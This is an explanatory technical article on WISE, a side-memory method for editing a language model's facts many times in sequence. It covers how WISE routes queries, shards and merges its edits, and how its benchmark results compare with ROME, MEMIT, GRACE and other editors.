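# WISE: a side-memory method for editing a language model's knowledge many times

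## Editing a model many times, and the trade-off found in earlier methods

WISE is a method for correcting or adding facts in a large language model, one after another, without retraining the model. Wang, Li and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Alibaba introduced it in *WISE*, a 2024 paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The method belongs to model editing, a field that looks for ways to make small, targeted changes to a trained model. Several older editing methods could make one change well, but after a hundred changes, most of them had either damaged the rest of the model or left corrections that worked only for the exact wording of the original question. WISE tries to avoid both problems by writing its corrections into a copy of one weight matrix and leaving the original unchanged.

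A language model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and some of it was wrong to begin with. Retraining can fix this, but it is too expensive to repeat whenever a fact changes, such as who a country's prime minister is. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2023) puts the training of Meta's first LLaMA model at 21 days on 2,048 A100 processors and more than $2.4 million. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, is cheaper, but a model trained on a handful of new facts tends to overfit them and forget others. Errors also turn up one at a time while people are using the model, and some, such as hate speech, can't wait for the next training run.

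An edit is one change to a model, made up of a query and the answer the model should now produce. Lifelong editing (or sequential editing) means applying edits one after another to the same model and testing all of them at the end. T is the number of edits made before that test. The hundredth edit has to preserve the 99 earlier edits as well as the original model's other behavior, and in most methods it starts from weights that those edits have already changed. According to *HoReN* (2026), the problem gets harder as T grows because the edits have to coexist.

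### Measuring an edit

One test case in WISE has the query "Which continent is Berkner Island in?" and the new answer "South America". The island is in Antarctica, but the test is whether the model adopts the new answer, true or not. The test case also includes a reworded query, "On which continent is Berkner Island located?", and an unrelated one about who gets the golden boot, football's top-scorer prize, if there is a tie.

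Each query feeds one measure. Reliability is the share of edited queries that the model answers with the new answer after all edits. Generalization is the share of reworded queries that it answers with the new answer. Locality is the share of unrelated queries on which the edited model answers as it did before editing. Write f for the original model, g for the model after all T edits, and 1[...] for a function that equals 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 if it doesn't. Then, summing over the T test cases:

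- reliability = (1/T) Σ 1[g(query) = new answer]
- generalization = (1/T) Σ 1[g(reworded query) = new answer]
- locality = (1/T) Σ 1[g(unrelated query) = f(unrelated query)]

Edits are judged only on the final model g, so an edit that worked at first but was later overwritten counts as a failure. Locality compares the model's answers with those it gave before editing, whether or not they were correct. If the model was wrong about the golden boot before editing, it must give the same wrong answer afterward. These measures are still in use. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) lists all three and adds a fourth criterion, that general abilities such as reasoning and instruction following survive the edits.

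The Berkner Island case comes from ZsRE, a question-answering data set widely used in editing papers. Its unrelated queries come from a separate collection of user questions. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues point out in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) that these queries share neither words nor meaning with the edits. This makes locality on ZsRE an easy test, at least for editors that leave the weights alone. A low score therefore means serious damage, but a high score is fairly weak evidence that an editor leaves unrelated answers unchanged. CounterFact, the other common data set, is harder because its unrelated prompts closely resemble the edited ones.

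### How the earlier editors work

Most editing methods change the feed-forward weights of a transformer, the architecture behind these models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward block has two weight matrices. The first, Wₖ, turns the incoming vector f into a long list of activations, a = σ(f·Wₖ), where σ is a simple nonlinear function. The second, the value matrix Wᵥ, turns those activations into the block's output, a·Wᵥ. The block can be read as a memory in which each activation measures how well the input matches some pattern, and the corresponding row of Wᵥ holds the information retrieved when the pattern matches. Researchers still dispute how accurate this interpretation is. Wang and colleagues rely on the more practical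 finding that edits to feed-forward weights have consistently worked better than edits elsewhere.

ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), computes the weight change directly. It first uses tracing experiments to find a middle layer whose feed-forward block seems to hold facts. It takes the activations at the last token of the subject (a token is a word or piece of a word) as a key k, then uses gradient descent to search for an output vector v that makes the model give the new answer. Finally, it replaces the old value matrix W with the matrix Ŵ that minimizes ‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖ subject to Ŵk = v, where K₀ holds the keys of facts that should stay as they are. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), can write thousands of facts in one step. It spreads the change over several layers and replaces the strict condition Ŵk = v with a least-squares fit.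 Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli show in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) that the two methods otherwise have the same objective.

The term that protects old facts works only for a limited number of edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when ROME or MEMIT makes edits one at a time, the model first forgets gradually, then collapses suddenly. For MEMIT on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the collapse came after about 1,400 edits. Wang and colleagues saw it within the first hundred edits on LLaMA-2-7B, so the breaking point seems to depend heavily on the model and the test.

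MEND trains a second, small network in advance. This network transforms the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would produce for an edit into one that makes the edit without disturbing unrelated outputs. It does this very well for a single edit, but by the tenth edit on LLaMA-2-7B all three scores were below 0.3. A likely reason is that the small network was trained on the original model, and after a few edits it is being applied to a different one.

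Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation (FT-EWC) trains the model further while penalizing changes to weights that mattered for past edits, as estimated by a statistic called the Fisher information. In this version, the penalty protects earlier edits but offers no obvious protection for knowledge from the original training, and locality was down to 0.02 after a single edit. FT-L, the paper's other fine-tuning baseline, limits how far the weights may move and had the opposite result, scoring 0.96 on locality after one edit but only 0.57 on reliability.

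SERAC leaves the main model unchanged and adds a small model beside it. If a classifier judges that a query falls within the scope of an edit, the small model answers. Wang and colleagues tested DEFER, a reimplementation of SERAC by Hartvigsen and colleagues that reduces the classifier and the small model to one-layer networks attached to a single layer of the main model. DEFER learns from the stream of edits without the additional training data that SERAC uses, so its poor scores are only weak evidence about SERAC.

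GRACE, also from Hartvigsen and colleagues, is a lookup table. For each new entry it stores a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector of activations that reaches a chosen layer when the model reads the query. The value is another vector, which GRACE trains until the model gives the new answer when that vector replaces the layer's output. For each later query, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the query's activations are within that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise the model runs as it did before editing.

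### The "impossible triangle"

Wang and colleagues tested these editors on LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, with edits from ZsRE. Scores are given as reliability / generalization / locality.

| Editor | What it changes | After 1 edit | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | weights, one layer | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.22 / 0.04 |
| MEMIT, one edit at a time | weights, several layers | 0.84 / 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.02 |
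| MEMIT, all edits in one batch | weights, several layers | 0.84 / 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.76 / 0.68 / 0.85 |
| MEND | weights, last few layers | 0.95 / 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| FT-EWC | weights | 0.96 / 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.74 / 0.08 |
| DEFER | small added networks | 0.68 / 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.20 / 0.12 / 0.27 |
| GRACE | lookup table | 0.99 / 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.15 / 1.00 |

In lifelong editing, reliability (edits hold), generalization (edits hold when prompts are reworded) and locality (unrelated answers stay the same) do not occur together, a pattern Wang and colleagues call an "impossible triangle". After 100 edits, FT-EWC keeps most of its edits, even when prompts are reworded, but changes nearly all unrelated answers. GRACE keeps its edits and leaves unrelated answers intact, but it mostly fails on reworded prompts. ROME fails on all three measures.

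The WISE paper explains the trade-off using two terms from the study of human memory. Long-term memory is the model's weights. The model can use knowledge stored there however someone phrases the question, so edits to weights generalize. But all facts share the same weights, so a new edit conflicts with old knowledge and with earlier edits. Working memory is the activations that a method like GRACE retrieves and inserts while the model is answering. This overwrites nothing, which is why reliability and locality are good. On this account, however, the model has only memorized a query and does not understand the edit.

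This fits FT-EWC and GRACE well. It also fits ROME better than the low scores suggest. ROME's reliability fell to 0.23 and its generalization to 0.22, so the edits that survived seem mostly to have worked for both the original and the rephrased wording. It fits DEFER badly, because DEFER leaves the model's weights unchanged but still scored only 0.27 on locality. Wang and colleagues attribute DEFER's weak generalization to the small size of the model it adds. The memory labels are also used loosely. The paper calls WISE's own store a "mid-term memory", while their conference slides call it "working memory". The labels are probably best treated as a way of sorting methods, and the mechanism behind GRACE's failure is more specific.

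### Why GRACE misses rewordings

For a rewording to work, its activations have to land within the radius of the right key. Two things get in the way.

The radii shrink each time a new edit's key falls close to an existing key with a different answer. If their radii would overlap, GRACE sets both to half the distance between the two keys. If the answers are the same, it widens the old entry to cover the new query. Wang and colleagues followed GRACE through 15 successive edits and found that the radii decayed exponentially. They tried initial radii from 1 to 500, and in every case the radii ended up too small to reach the rewordings, though small enough to keep unrelated queries out. That gives the low generalization and high locality shown in the table.

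The other obstacle to generalization is GRACE's key, which is the activation at the last token of the query. LLaMA, Mistral and the GPT models are decoder-only, meaning that they read text from left to right and predict the next token, and in such models this activation seems to be a poor summary of the whole sentence's meaning. Shrinking radii can't fully explain GRACE's weak generalization, because it was already only 0.36 after a single edit, when there were no other edits to collide with.

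Other groups have found the same weakness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing for LLMs4Code*, measured last-token distances from edited queries in CodeLlama, a model for writing code. The distances to rewordings and to unrelated queries overlapped so much that no fixed radius could separate the rewordings from the unrelated queries. Rizwan and colleagues describe a "lexical bias" in the activations of several models. The activations for the prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" are often closer to those for "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to those for "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", because shared words affect the distance more than shared meaning does.

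GRACE's own paper reports that edits do generalize to unseen inputs, and the discrepancy comes mostly from differences in the tests. Hartvigsen and colleagues edited T5-small (60 million parameters), BERT (110 million) and GPT2-XL (1.5 billion). On ZsRE they used T5, which has an encoder that reads the whole question before the model answers. After 1,000 edits it scored 0.96 on past edits, but those edits were 200 questions in five wordings each, so the rewordings were themselves among the edits. The paper measured retained knowledge as accuracy on the model's original test questions, which fell from 0.72 to 0.69, whereas locality measures whether answers stay unchanged. A separate experiment, also on T5, did test unseen rewordings. Scores rose steadily as edits accumulated, especially with larger radii and middle layers, but other wordings of the same questions could already be in the table.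 GPT2-XL was the only decoder-only model in the paper, and its task, replacing false sentences in biographies, had no rewordings.

Rizwan and colleagues later ran GRACE on both kinds of model with 1,000 ZsRE edits. Generalization was 0.993 on T5-small and 0.010 on GPT2-XL. This supports the point about decoder-only models, though T5's high generalization came with a locality of only 0.73. On CounterFact, which is harder because the unrelated prompts look like the edits, generalization on T5 was only 0.140. An encoder helps, but apparently not enough on the harder test.

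### How impossible is it?

Wang and colleagues observed the triangle in experimental results and did not prove that the three goals conflict. They also say that WISE overcomes it, so "impossible" can only mean that the earlier editing methods they compared had not achieved all three goals.

There is also evidence that retrieval can generalize if the keys are better. Li and colleagues built a variant, A-GRACE, that averages the activations of all tokens and passes them through a small encoder trained to place rewordings close together and unrelated queries far apart. On a code-summarization task with CodeLlama, generalization rose from 11% to 97% and locality barely changed. This is evidence against the idea that retrieved activations can't carry an edit over to new phrasings, because the stored values worked once the lookup found them. On a code-generation task, however, the trade-off returned,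 with generalization rising from almost zero to 65% while locality fell from 93% to 37%.

The trade-off also appears in newer comparisons. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that rival editors with high locality on CounterFact got it by giving up much of their reliability and generalization. But not every editor makes this trade-off. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports reliability, generalization and locality scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.99 for its own editor after 7,000 ZsRE edits on LLaMA-3, compared with 1.00, 0.31 and 1.00 for GRACE.

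Changing weights directly is expected to ruin locality, but the original table contains an exception. MEMIT, which changes weights directly, scored 0.76/0.68/0.85 when it made all 100 edits in one batch. These scores are not outstanding, but none has collapsed. When MEMIT made the edits one at a time, it scored 0.02 on all three measures. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from adding computed changes on top of one another, and less of it from storing edits in the weights.

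Batching suits lifelong editing poorly because someone has to collect the errors first, and the model keeps making them until the batch runs. One could redo the whole batch on the original model whenever a new error turns up, but each correction would then require redoing a growing number of earlier ones.

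## How WISE stores edits and decides when to use them

To make the Berkner Island edit, WISE copies the value matrix Wᵥ (the main memory) of a single layer and trains the copy W′ (the side memory) until the model answers "South America" with the copy in place. For each later query, WISE chooses which matrix the layer uses.

Nothing else in the model changes, so a query that goes through the main memory gets the same answer as before any editing. Locality therefore depends almost entirely on this routing decision. Generalization depends both on a reworded query reaching the side memory and on the side memory answering it correctly.

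Keeping the original matrix also makes editing reversible. As *HoReN* points out, WISE never merges the side memory into that matrix, so deleting the side memory restores the old model. Removing a single edit is harder because many edits share the same weights.

### Which layer to copy

LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and WISE copies the value matrix of layer 27. Wang and colleagues chose a mid-to-late layer because early layers mostly handle basic features such as parts of speech, while later ones handle relations such as which noun a pronoun refers to. Activations also change little from one late layer to the next, which should limit side effects.

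In tests with the side memory at different depths, layer 26 gave about 80% reliability and generalization and 100% locality. Intermediate layers did worse than layer 26 but much better than early ones. Layers 0, 1 and 31 were ineffective, with locality as low as 9.6%. Locality that low suggests a routing failure, because unrelated queries keep their old answers whenever WISE routes them correctly. The side memory has to be in a layer whose activations show what a query is about.

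WISE edits the model about twenty layers after the point where it seems to recall facts. When Wang and colleagues ran ROME's tracing analysis on LLaMA-2-7B, it pointed to layers 4 to 8, and they had ROME and MEMIT edit there. WISE probably doesn't change how the model recalls the old fact, but overrides the answer in a later layer.

### The routing score

Let a(x) be the activations that reach the value matrix when the model reads a query x. The routing score is the size of the difference between the outputs of the two memories:

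s(x) = ‖a(x)·(W′ − Wᵥ)‖₂

Before the first edit, the matrices are identical and every query scores zero. Training then changes some of the copy's weights, and a query scores high if its activations are large at the inputs to those weights. WISE uses these weight changes both to store the edit and to recognize queries about it, so unlike GRACE, it keeps no table of stored keys.

Ordinary training wouldn't reliably give edited queries high scores and unrelated ones low scores, so WISE trains for this as well. The loss for an edit is

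L = −log P(new answer | query) + Lₐ

The first term is the usual language-model loss. The routing loss Lₐ compares the edited query e with an unrelated query i:

Lₐ = max(0, s(i) − α) + max(0, β − s(e)) + max(0, γ − (s(e) − s(i)))

Wang and colleagues set α = 5, β = 20 and γ = 10. The loss penalizes an unrelated query that scores above 5, an edited query that scores below 20, and a gap of less than 10 between them. Suppose the edited query, about Berkner Island, scores 18 and the unrelated query, about the golden boot, scores 7. The unrelated query is 2 too high, the edited query is 2 too low, and the gap of 11 is wide enough, so the loss is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. If the edited query scored only 12, the loss would be 2 + 8 + 5 = 15.

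With these settings, the gap term has no effect once the other two terms are satisfied, because scores of at least 20 and at most 5 are already at least 15 apart. It contributes only when the scores are too close together.

The routing loss requires unrelated text at editing time. WISE also trains each edit with ten random prefixes before it, each ten tokens long, which the model generates itself. The prefixes are meant to keep the edit from depending on the context in which it was learned. When Wang and colleagues left them out, reliability after 1,000 edits fell by 0.15 and generalization by 0.17. The prefixes change only the text before the question, so WISE never trains on a reworded question.

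### The threshold

WISE records the score of each edit and uses the lowest score so far as its threshold, ε. Queries that score above ε go through the side memory, and all others go through the main memory.

Suppose the Berkner Island edit is the only one so far and ends training with a score of 18, which makes the threshold 18. If "On which continent is Berkner Island located?" scores 15, it goes through the main memory and gets the old answer, however well the side memory has learned the new one. The routing loss doesn't prevent this, because it raises only the original wording's score.

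As edits accumulate, the threshold can fall but never rise. If the next edit scores 12, the threshold drops to 12 for every query. Assuming the other scores stay the same, the rewording at 15 is now routed to the side memory, but so is an unrelated query at 13. A falling threshold sends more queries to the side memory, whereas GRACE's shrinking radii make its edits apply to fewer queries. One poorly trained edit is enough to lower the threshold for all later queries. The main protection for locality is the routing loss, which keeps the scores of unrelated queries low.

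On ZsRE that protection seems to have worked. Wang and colleagues scored 1,000 queries and found that nearly all the unrelated queries scored below 10, while WISE sent edited queries and unseen rewordings to the side memory. But ZsRE's unrelated queries are easy to tell apart from the edits. On a second data set, in which the edits replace false sentences in longer passages, nearly all the unrelated queries scored below 20, a much looser bound given the training target of 5.

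In the published pseudo-code, WISE records an edit's score when it makes the edit, but later training and merging change the side memory. An old edit's score can therefore fall below the threshold. For the edit that set the threshold, any drop in score is enough.

The WISE paper doesn't specify how to combine the scores of a query's tokens. A layer produces a separate set of activations for each token, so a query of ten tokens has ten scores, but in the pseudo-code WISE computes one score and makes one decision for the whole query. *HoReN* describes the routing as token by token, with high-scoring tokens going through the side memory and the rest through the main memory. The difference could matter for long prompts. If a question about Berkner Island follows a page of unrelated text, an average over all tokens might fall below the threshold, while token-by-token routing could still send the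 island's name through the side memory.

### Splitting edits into shards

A thousand edits trained one after another into the same weights would tend to overwrite each other. WISE therefore divides the edits into k shards and gives each shard its own copy of the side memory. For each copy it draws a random mask M, a grid of zeros and ones in which a share ρ of the entries are ones. Training changes only the weights where the mask has a one:

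W′ ← W′ − η(M ⊙ g)

Here g is the gradient, η is the learning rate and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The remaining weights stay unchanged, so the layer keeps working normally. The default is two shards with a mask ratio ρ of 0.2.

In LLaMA-2-7B, the value matrix measures 11,008 by 4,096, or about 45.1 million weights. Each shard trains 20% of them, about 9.0 million. The masks are independent, so a given weight falls into both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the two shards share about 1.8 million weights. Wang and colleagues state a general theorem that any two shards share a fraction ρ² of the weights, and all k shards share ρᵏ. These are expected values, but in a matrix this large the actual overlap would typically be within a few thousand weights of 1.8 million.

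The paper concludes that different shards "will not conflict with each other", which is too strong. A fifth of each shard's weights also belong to the other shard. Even weights that belong to only one shard can interfere once the shards are merged into one matrix, because the layer's output adds up the effects of all the weights, and each shard was trained without the other's changes. The original problem also remains within each shard. With 1,000 edits and two shards, 500 edits go one by one into the same 9.0 million weights, and no term in the loss preserves the first 499 answers while the model learns the last.

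Wang and colleagues justify the masks in terms of "knowledge density", the number of edits per trained weight. They argue that the model may overfit when density is low, with a few edits spread over the whole matrix, and that edits conflict when density is high, with too many sharing a small space. In their conference slides, they recommend a moderate density. For 1,000 edits, the default masks reduce the number of weights per edit from about 45,000 to about 18,000, so density is 2.5 times as high. In general, masking multiplies density by 1/(kρ), which increases it whenever kρ is below 1.

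The evidence for this argument is mixed. With two shards, the authors indeed found that a mask ratio of 0.2 worked best, and they conclude that a fifth of the matrix can hold at least 500 edits. But with more shards the best ratio rose, and the best settings were always those where ρᵏ was closest to 0.03. For four shards, that rule gives a ratio of about 0.42 and a kρ of about 1.7. Density would then be lower than with no masks, so raising density can't be the whole reason sharding works.

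### Merging the shards

Once the shards are full, WISE combines their copies into a single side memory. For each copy it computes the change from the original matrix, W′ − Wᵥ, and then merges these changes with a method from *TIES-Merging* (2023). That method was designed for combining models fine-tuned on different tasks, where many small changes are noise and different models may push the same weight in opposite directions. As *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out, it has three steps:

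1. Trim: set the smallest changes to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and keep the sign of the total.
3. Merge: for each weight, average only the changes that have the elected sign.

Here are the steps for four weights and two shards, with any change smaller than 0.1 trimmed. A zero in a shard's own row means its mask left that weight unchanged.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
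|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in shard A | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.02 |
| Change in shard B | +0.4 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Shard A after trimming | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | − |
| TIES result | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Plain average | +0.5 | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.14 |

The shards' changes to weight 1 agree, so TIES and plain averaging give the same result. Their changes to weight 2 conflict, so TIES keeps shard B's larger change and drops shard A's, losing whatever shard A had stored in that weight. Only shard A trained weight 3, so TIES keeps its full change, while plain averaging cuts it in half.

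Wang and colleagues compared several merging methods on 100 ZsRE edits, with 50 edits in each of two copies.

| Merging method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| TIES without trimming | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Plain averaging | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Spherical interpolation (Slerp) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Random deletion and rescaling (DARE) | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
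| DARE with sign election | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

Most of the advantage over plain averaging remains without trimming. The authors attribute the weaker results of averaging, Slerp and DARE to ignoring the direction of changes where shards overlap. For plain averaging, that is probably only part of the explanation. At the default mask ratio, about 80% of the weights trained in one shard are not trained in the other, like weight 3 above, and averaging halves the changes to them. Sign conflicts can affect only the remaining 20%.

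DARE with sign election did poorly even though it accounts for the direction of changes, which suggests that deleting changes at random destroys edits. Trimming the smallest changes seems to do little harm and may help. The results come from one test on 100 edits, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

Wang and colleagues compared overlapping masks with masks that share no weights, using 1,000 edits, and found that some overlap usually helps, even though it might cause conflicts. With five shards at a mask ratio of 0.2, overlap raised reliability from 0.64 to 0.73 and generalization from 0.61 to 0.68. With two or three shards, reliability rose by only 0.03, and in one of the two-shard settings generalization was slightly better without overlap (0.73 against 0.72). Locality was 1.00 throughout.

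The authors suggest that shared weights act as "anchors" that help the shards fit together. This is plausible, but the test doesn't rule out another explanation. Five non-overlapping masks at a ratio of 0.2 cover the whole matrix, while five random masks leave about a third of it untouched, and those untouched weights could also reduce interference. If anchors are the explanation, they are more likely to be weights shared by some of the shards than by all of them. Only about 14,000 of the 45.1 million weights would fall into all five random masks. That share, 0.0003, is also far from the 0.03 that worked best in the other test.

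### WISE-Merge and WISE-Retrieve

WISE-Merge, the default version, keeps one side memory and merges again as further shards fill up. No matter how many edits it has made, it needs only one extra matrix and computes only one routing score per query. The drawback is that this matrix has to hold every edit.

WISE-Retrieve keeps several side memories. In the pseudo-code, it merges a set of k shards into one side memory, then makes a new copy of the original matrix for the next edits. For each query, it computes a routing score for every side memory and picks the one with the highest. If that score is above the threshold, the layer uses that side memory. Otherwise, it uses the main memory.

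Each side memory then holds fewer edits, but storage and running time grow with the number of side memories. WISE-Retrieve can also correctly recognize that a query concerns an edit but pick the wrong side memory, an error WISE-Merge can't make. The routing loss trains each side memory to distinguish its edits from unrelated text, but not from edits stored in other side memories, so a question about one island might also score high in a side memory that holds an edit about a different island. Wang and colleagues tried an extra loss term that replays earlier edits and penalizes a new side memory for scoring above 5 on them. They also propose combining the two versions by keeping side memories separate while there is room and merging some when storage runs short.

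## What the authors' 2024 experiments showed

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested WISE on three open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters each (LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-J-6B). Unless noted otherwise, the results below are for WISE-Merge. Every editor except batch MEMIT received its edits one at a time. The researchers gave the other editors the same random prefixes as WISE, so the prefixes alone can't explain WISE's lead.

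### After 1,000 question-answering edits

The main test used 1,000 random cases from ZsRE. Scores are again given as reliability / generalization / locality, and the average is the mean of the three.

| Editor | LLaMA-2-7B | Average | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 0.77 / 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.79 |
| GRACE | 0.93 / 0.08 / 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 / 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.67 |
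| MEMIT, all edits in one batch | 0.69 / 0.65 / 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.68 |
| FT-EWC | 0.76 / 0.69 / 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.76 / 0.69 / 0.09 | 0.51 |

ROME, MEND, DEFER and one-at-a-time MEMIT all scored 0.04 or less on reliability.

WISE was the best balanced of these editors, but GRACE was more reliable on both models. On LLaMA, WISE beat FT-EWC by only 0.01 on reliability and 0.03 on generalization, so nearly all of its advantage was in locality. On Mistral, FT-EWC and batch MEMIT both did slightly better than WISE on reliability and generalization. WISE's edits were therefore about as good as those of the better weight-changing methods, but they didn't disturb unrelated answers. This is an improvement, though ZsRE is an easy test of locality.

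On LLaMA, WISE's average score was 16 percentage points higher than that of GRACE, the second-best method, and 18 points higher than that of batch MEMIT. On Mistral, WISE led batch MEMIT by 11 points. The paper reports the leads over batch MEMIT as 18% and 11% over "the nearest competitor", although GRACE was closer on LLaMA.

Averaging can also obscure a low score. GRACE came second despite failing on nearly all rewordings, because its other two scores were close to 1. Comparing the editors by their weakest scores avoids this problem. WISE still comes first, but it leads batch MEMIT by only 0.10 on LLaMA (0.72 against 0.62) and 0.05 on Mistral (0.67 against 0.62).

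Before any editing, LLaMA scored 0.36 on this data set and Mistral 0.39. WISE roughly doubled LLaMA's score, while ROME lowered it to 0.01. LLaMA's starting score is surprisingly high, since some of the new answers are false and the unedited model would not be expected to give them. It is also hard to reconcile with GRACE's 0.08 on generalization. When GRACE fails to match a rewording to a stored edit, the model runs as it did before editing, so it should score about as well on those rewordings as the unedited model. Either GRACE retrieved the wrong entries for many rewordings, or the two figures come from different scoring methods.

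### Longer passages and new entities

ZsRE answers are usually a few words long. To test longer text, Wang and colleagues used SelfCheckGPT, a set of Wikipedia-style passages in which GPT-3 had written highly inaccurate sentences. Each edit replaces one of these sentences with the corresponding sentence from Wikipedia. One passage is a short biography of the anatomist Heinz Christian Pander.

Matching a whole passage word for word is too strict a test, so the authors measured reliability by perplexity, which shows how strongly a model expects a given text. For a text of n tokens,

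perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

Lower perplexity is better. A model that was certain of every token would score 1, and one choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step would score 10. The scores after 600 edits were as follows.

| Editor | LLaMA-2-7B: perplexity | Locality | Mistral-7B: perplexity | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 27.4 | – | 19.4 | – |
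| WISE | 3.12 | 0.99 | 5.21 | 0.93 |
| FT-EWC | 4.56 | 0.24 | 5.46 | 0.25 |
| GRACE | 9.34 | 1.00 | 9.57 | 1.00 |
| MEMIT, all edits in one batch | 13.47 | 0.94 | 7.28 | 0.95 |

WISE had the lowest perplexity on both models. On LLaMA, its perplexity of 3.12 means the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 0.32, compared with 0.04 before editing. On Mistral, WISE was only slightly ahead of FT-EWC, but FT-EWC had changed most of the model's unrelated output. GRACE did much worse here than on ZsRE. The authors suggest this is because it trains too few numbers to fit a long text, which seems right. A GRACE entry for LLaMA-2-7B is a vector of 4,096 numbers, whereas a WISE shard has about 9.0 million trainable weights, although many edits share them.

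WISE's perplexity rose quickly toward the end of the test. After 100 edits it was still 1.14 on LLaMA and 1.31 on Mistral, so most of the increase came between the 100th edit and the 600th.

SelfCheckGPT has no reworded prompts, so this test measures reliability and locality but not generalization. The authors also left out passages of more than 254 tokens because the longest ones would not fit in the memory of an 80-gigabyte graphics processor. That reduced the data set from 1,392 cases to 906, of which 306 were used to train MEND. Perplexity is calculated with the correct earlier text supplied to the model, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the model would write the corrected sentence by itself.

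The last data set, Temporal, tests whether an edit carries over to natural text about things that became known after 2019. Wang and colleagues used GPT-J-6B here because its training data ends in 2020. Each prompt comes from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article. The edit trains the model to continue the prompt with a paragraph written by GPT-4, and the test checks how well the model predicts the article's real continuation. A case counts as a success if the loss on the real text is below −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

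After 75 edits, WISE succeeded in 37% of cases, compared with 28% for GRACE, 27% for batch MEMIT and 21% for the unedited model. Its lead over GRACE was small, about seven cases, and it still failed more than 60% of the time.

The prompt is the same in training and testing, so GRACE's main weakness, failing to recognize a reworded prompt, shouldn't matter here. The test therefore mostly compares what the editors store. The authors argue that GRACE and MEMIT search for a single vector at a single token, which limits what they can learn and differs from how the model was originally trained. WISE trains weights with the ordinary language-model loss. That difference would explain why WISE's edits transfer somewhat better to unseen text.

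### What the routing loss costs

Wang and colleagues repeated the ZsRE test on LLaMA without the routing loss, the part of the training that separates the scores of edited and unrelated queries.

| Edits | With routing loss | Without routing loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 / 0.92 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.94 / 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.90 / 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.90 / 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.85 / 0.81 |
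| 1,000 | 0.77 / 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.79 / 0.72 |

After 1,000 edits, the routing loss raises locality by 28 points and lowers reliability and generalization by 7 points each. Both effects are larger than after 100 edits.

The routing loss probably lowers the two measures other than locality for two reasons. It trains the same weights as the answer loss, so each limits what the other can achieve. Without the routing loss, more queries may also go through the side memory, including edited and reworded ones that would otherwise have fallen below the threshold. WISE therefore still has a trade-off between locality and the other two measures. The routing loss makes that trade-off favorable, at least for users who care about all three equally, but someone who mainly wants the corrections to hold might prefer to leave it out.

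Even without the routing loss, WISE averaged 0.78, well above any other editor. Much of its advantage therefore comes from keeping the edits in a separate matrix and using that matrix only when a threshold is exceeded.

The random prefixes matter more for making the edits succeed. Without them, WISE's reliability and generalization after 1,000 edits would be about 0.62 and 0.55, below the 0.69 and 0.65 that batch MEMIT scored with prefixes.

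### Up to 3,000 edits

Wang and colleagues then extended the ZsRE test on LLaMA to 3,000 edits and included WISE-Retrieve, which keeps several side memories. They also calculated its upper limit, called the "oracle", by assuming that every query goes to the correct memory. Each cell below gives the score after 2,000 edits, then the score after 3,000.

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Average |
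|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE-Merge | 0.66 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.56 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.76 → 0.71 |
| WISE-Retrieve | 0.68 → 0.61 | 0.64 → 0.58 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.77 → 0.73 |
| WISE-Retrieve, perfect routing | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.72 → 0.70 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.83 → 0.82 |
| GRACE | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.66 → 0.66 |
| MEMIT, all edits in one batch | 0.64 → 0.58 | 0.58 → 0.53 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.59 → 0.53 |

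WISE scaled well mainly in locality, though the authors describe the method as highly scalable. WISE-Merge's reliability fell from 0.77 after 1,000 edits to 0.58 after 3,000, the same as batch MEMIT's. After 3,000 edits, its average was only 5 points above GRACE's.

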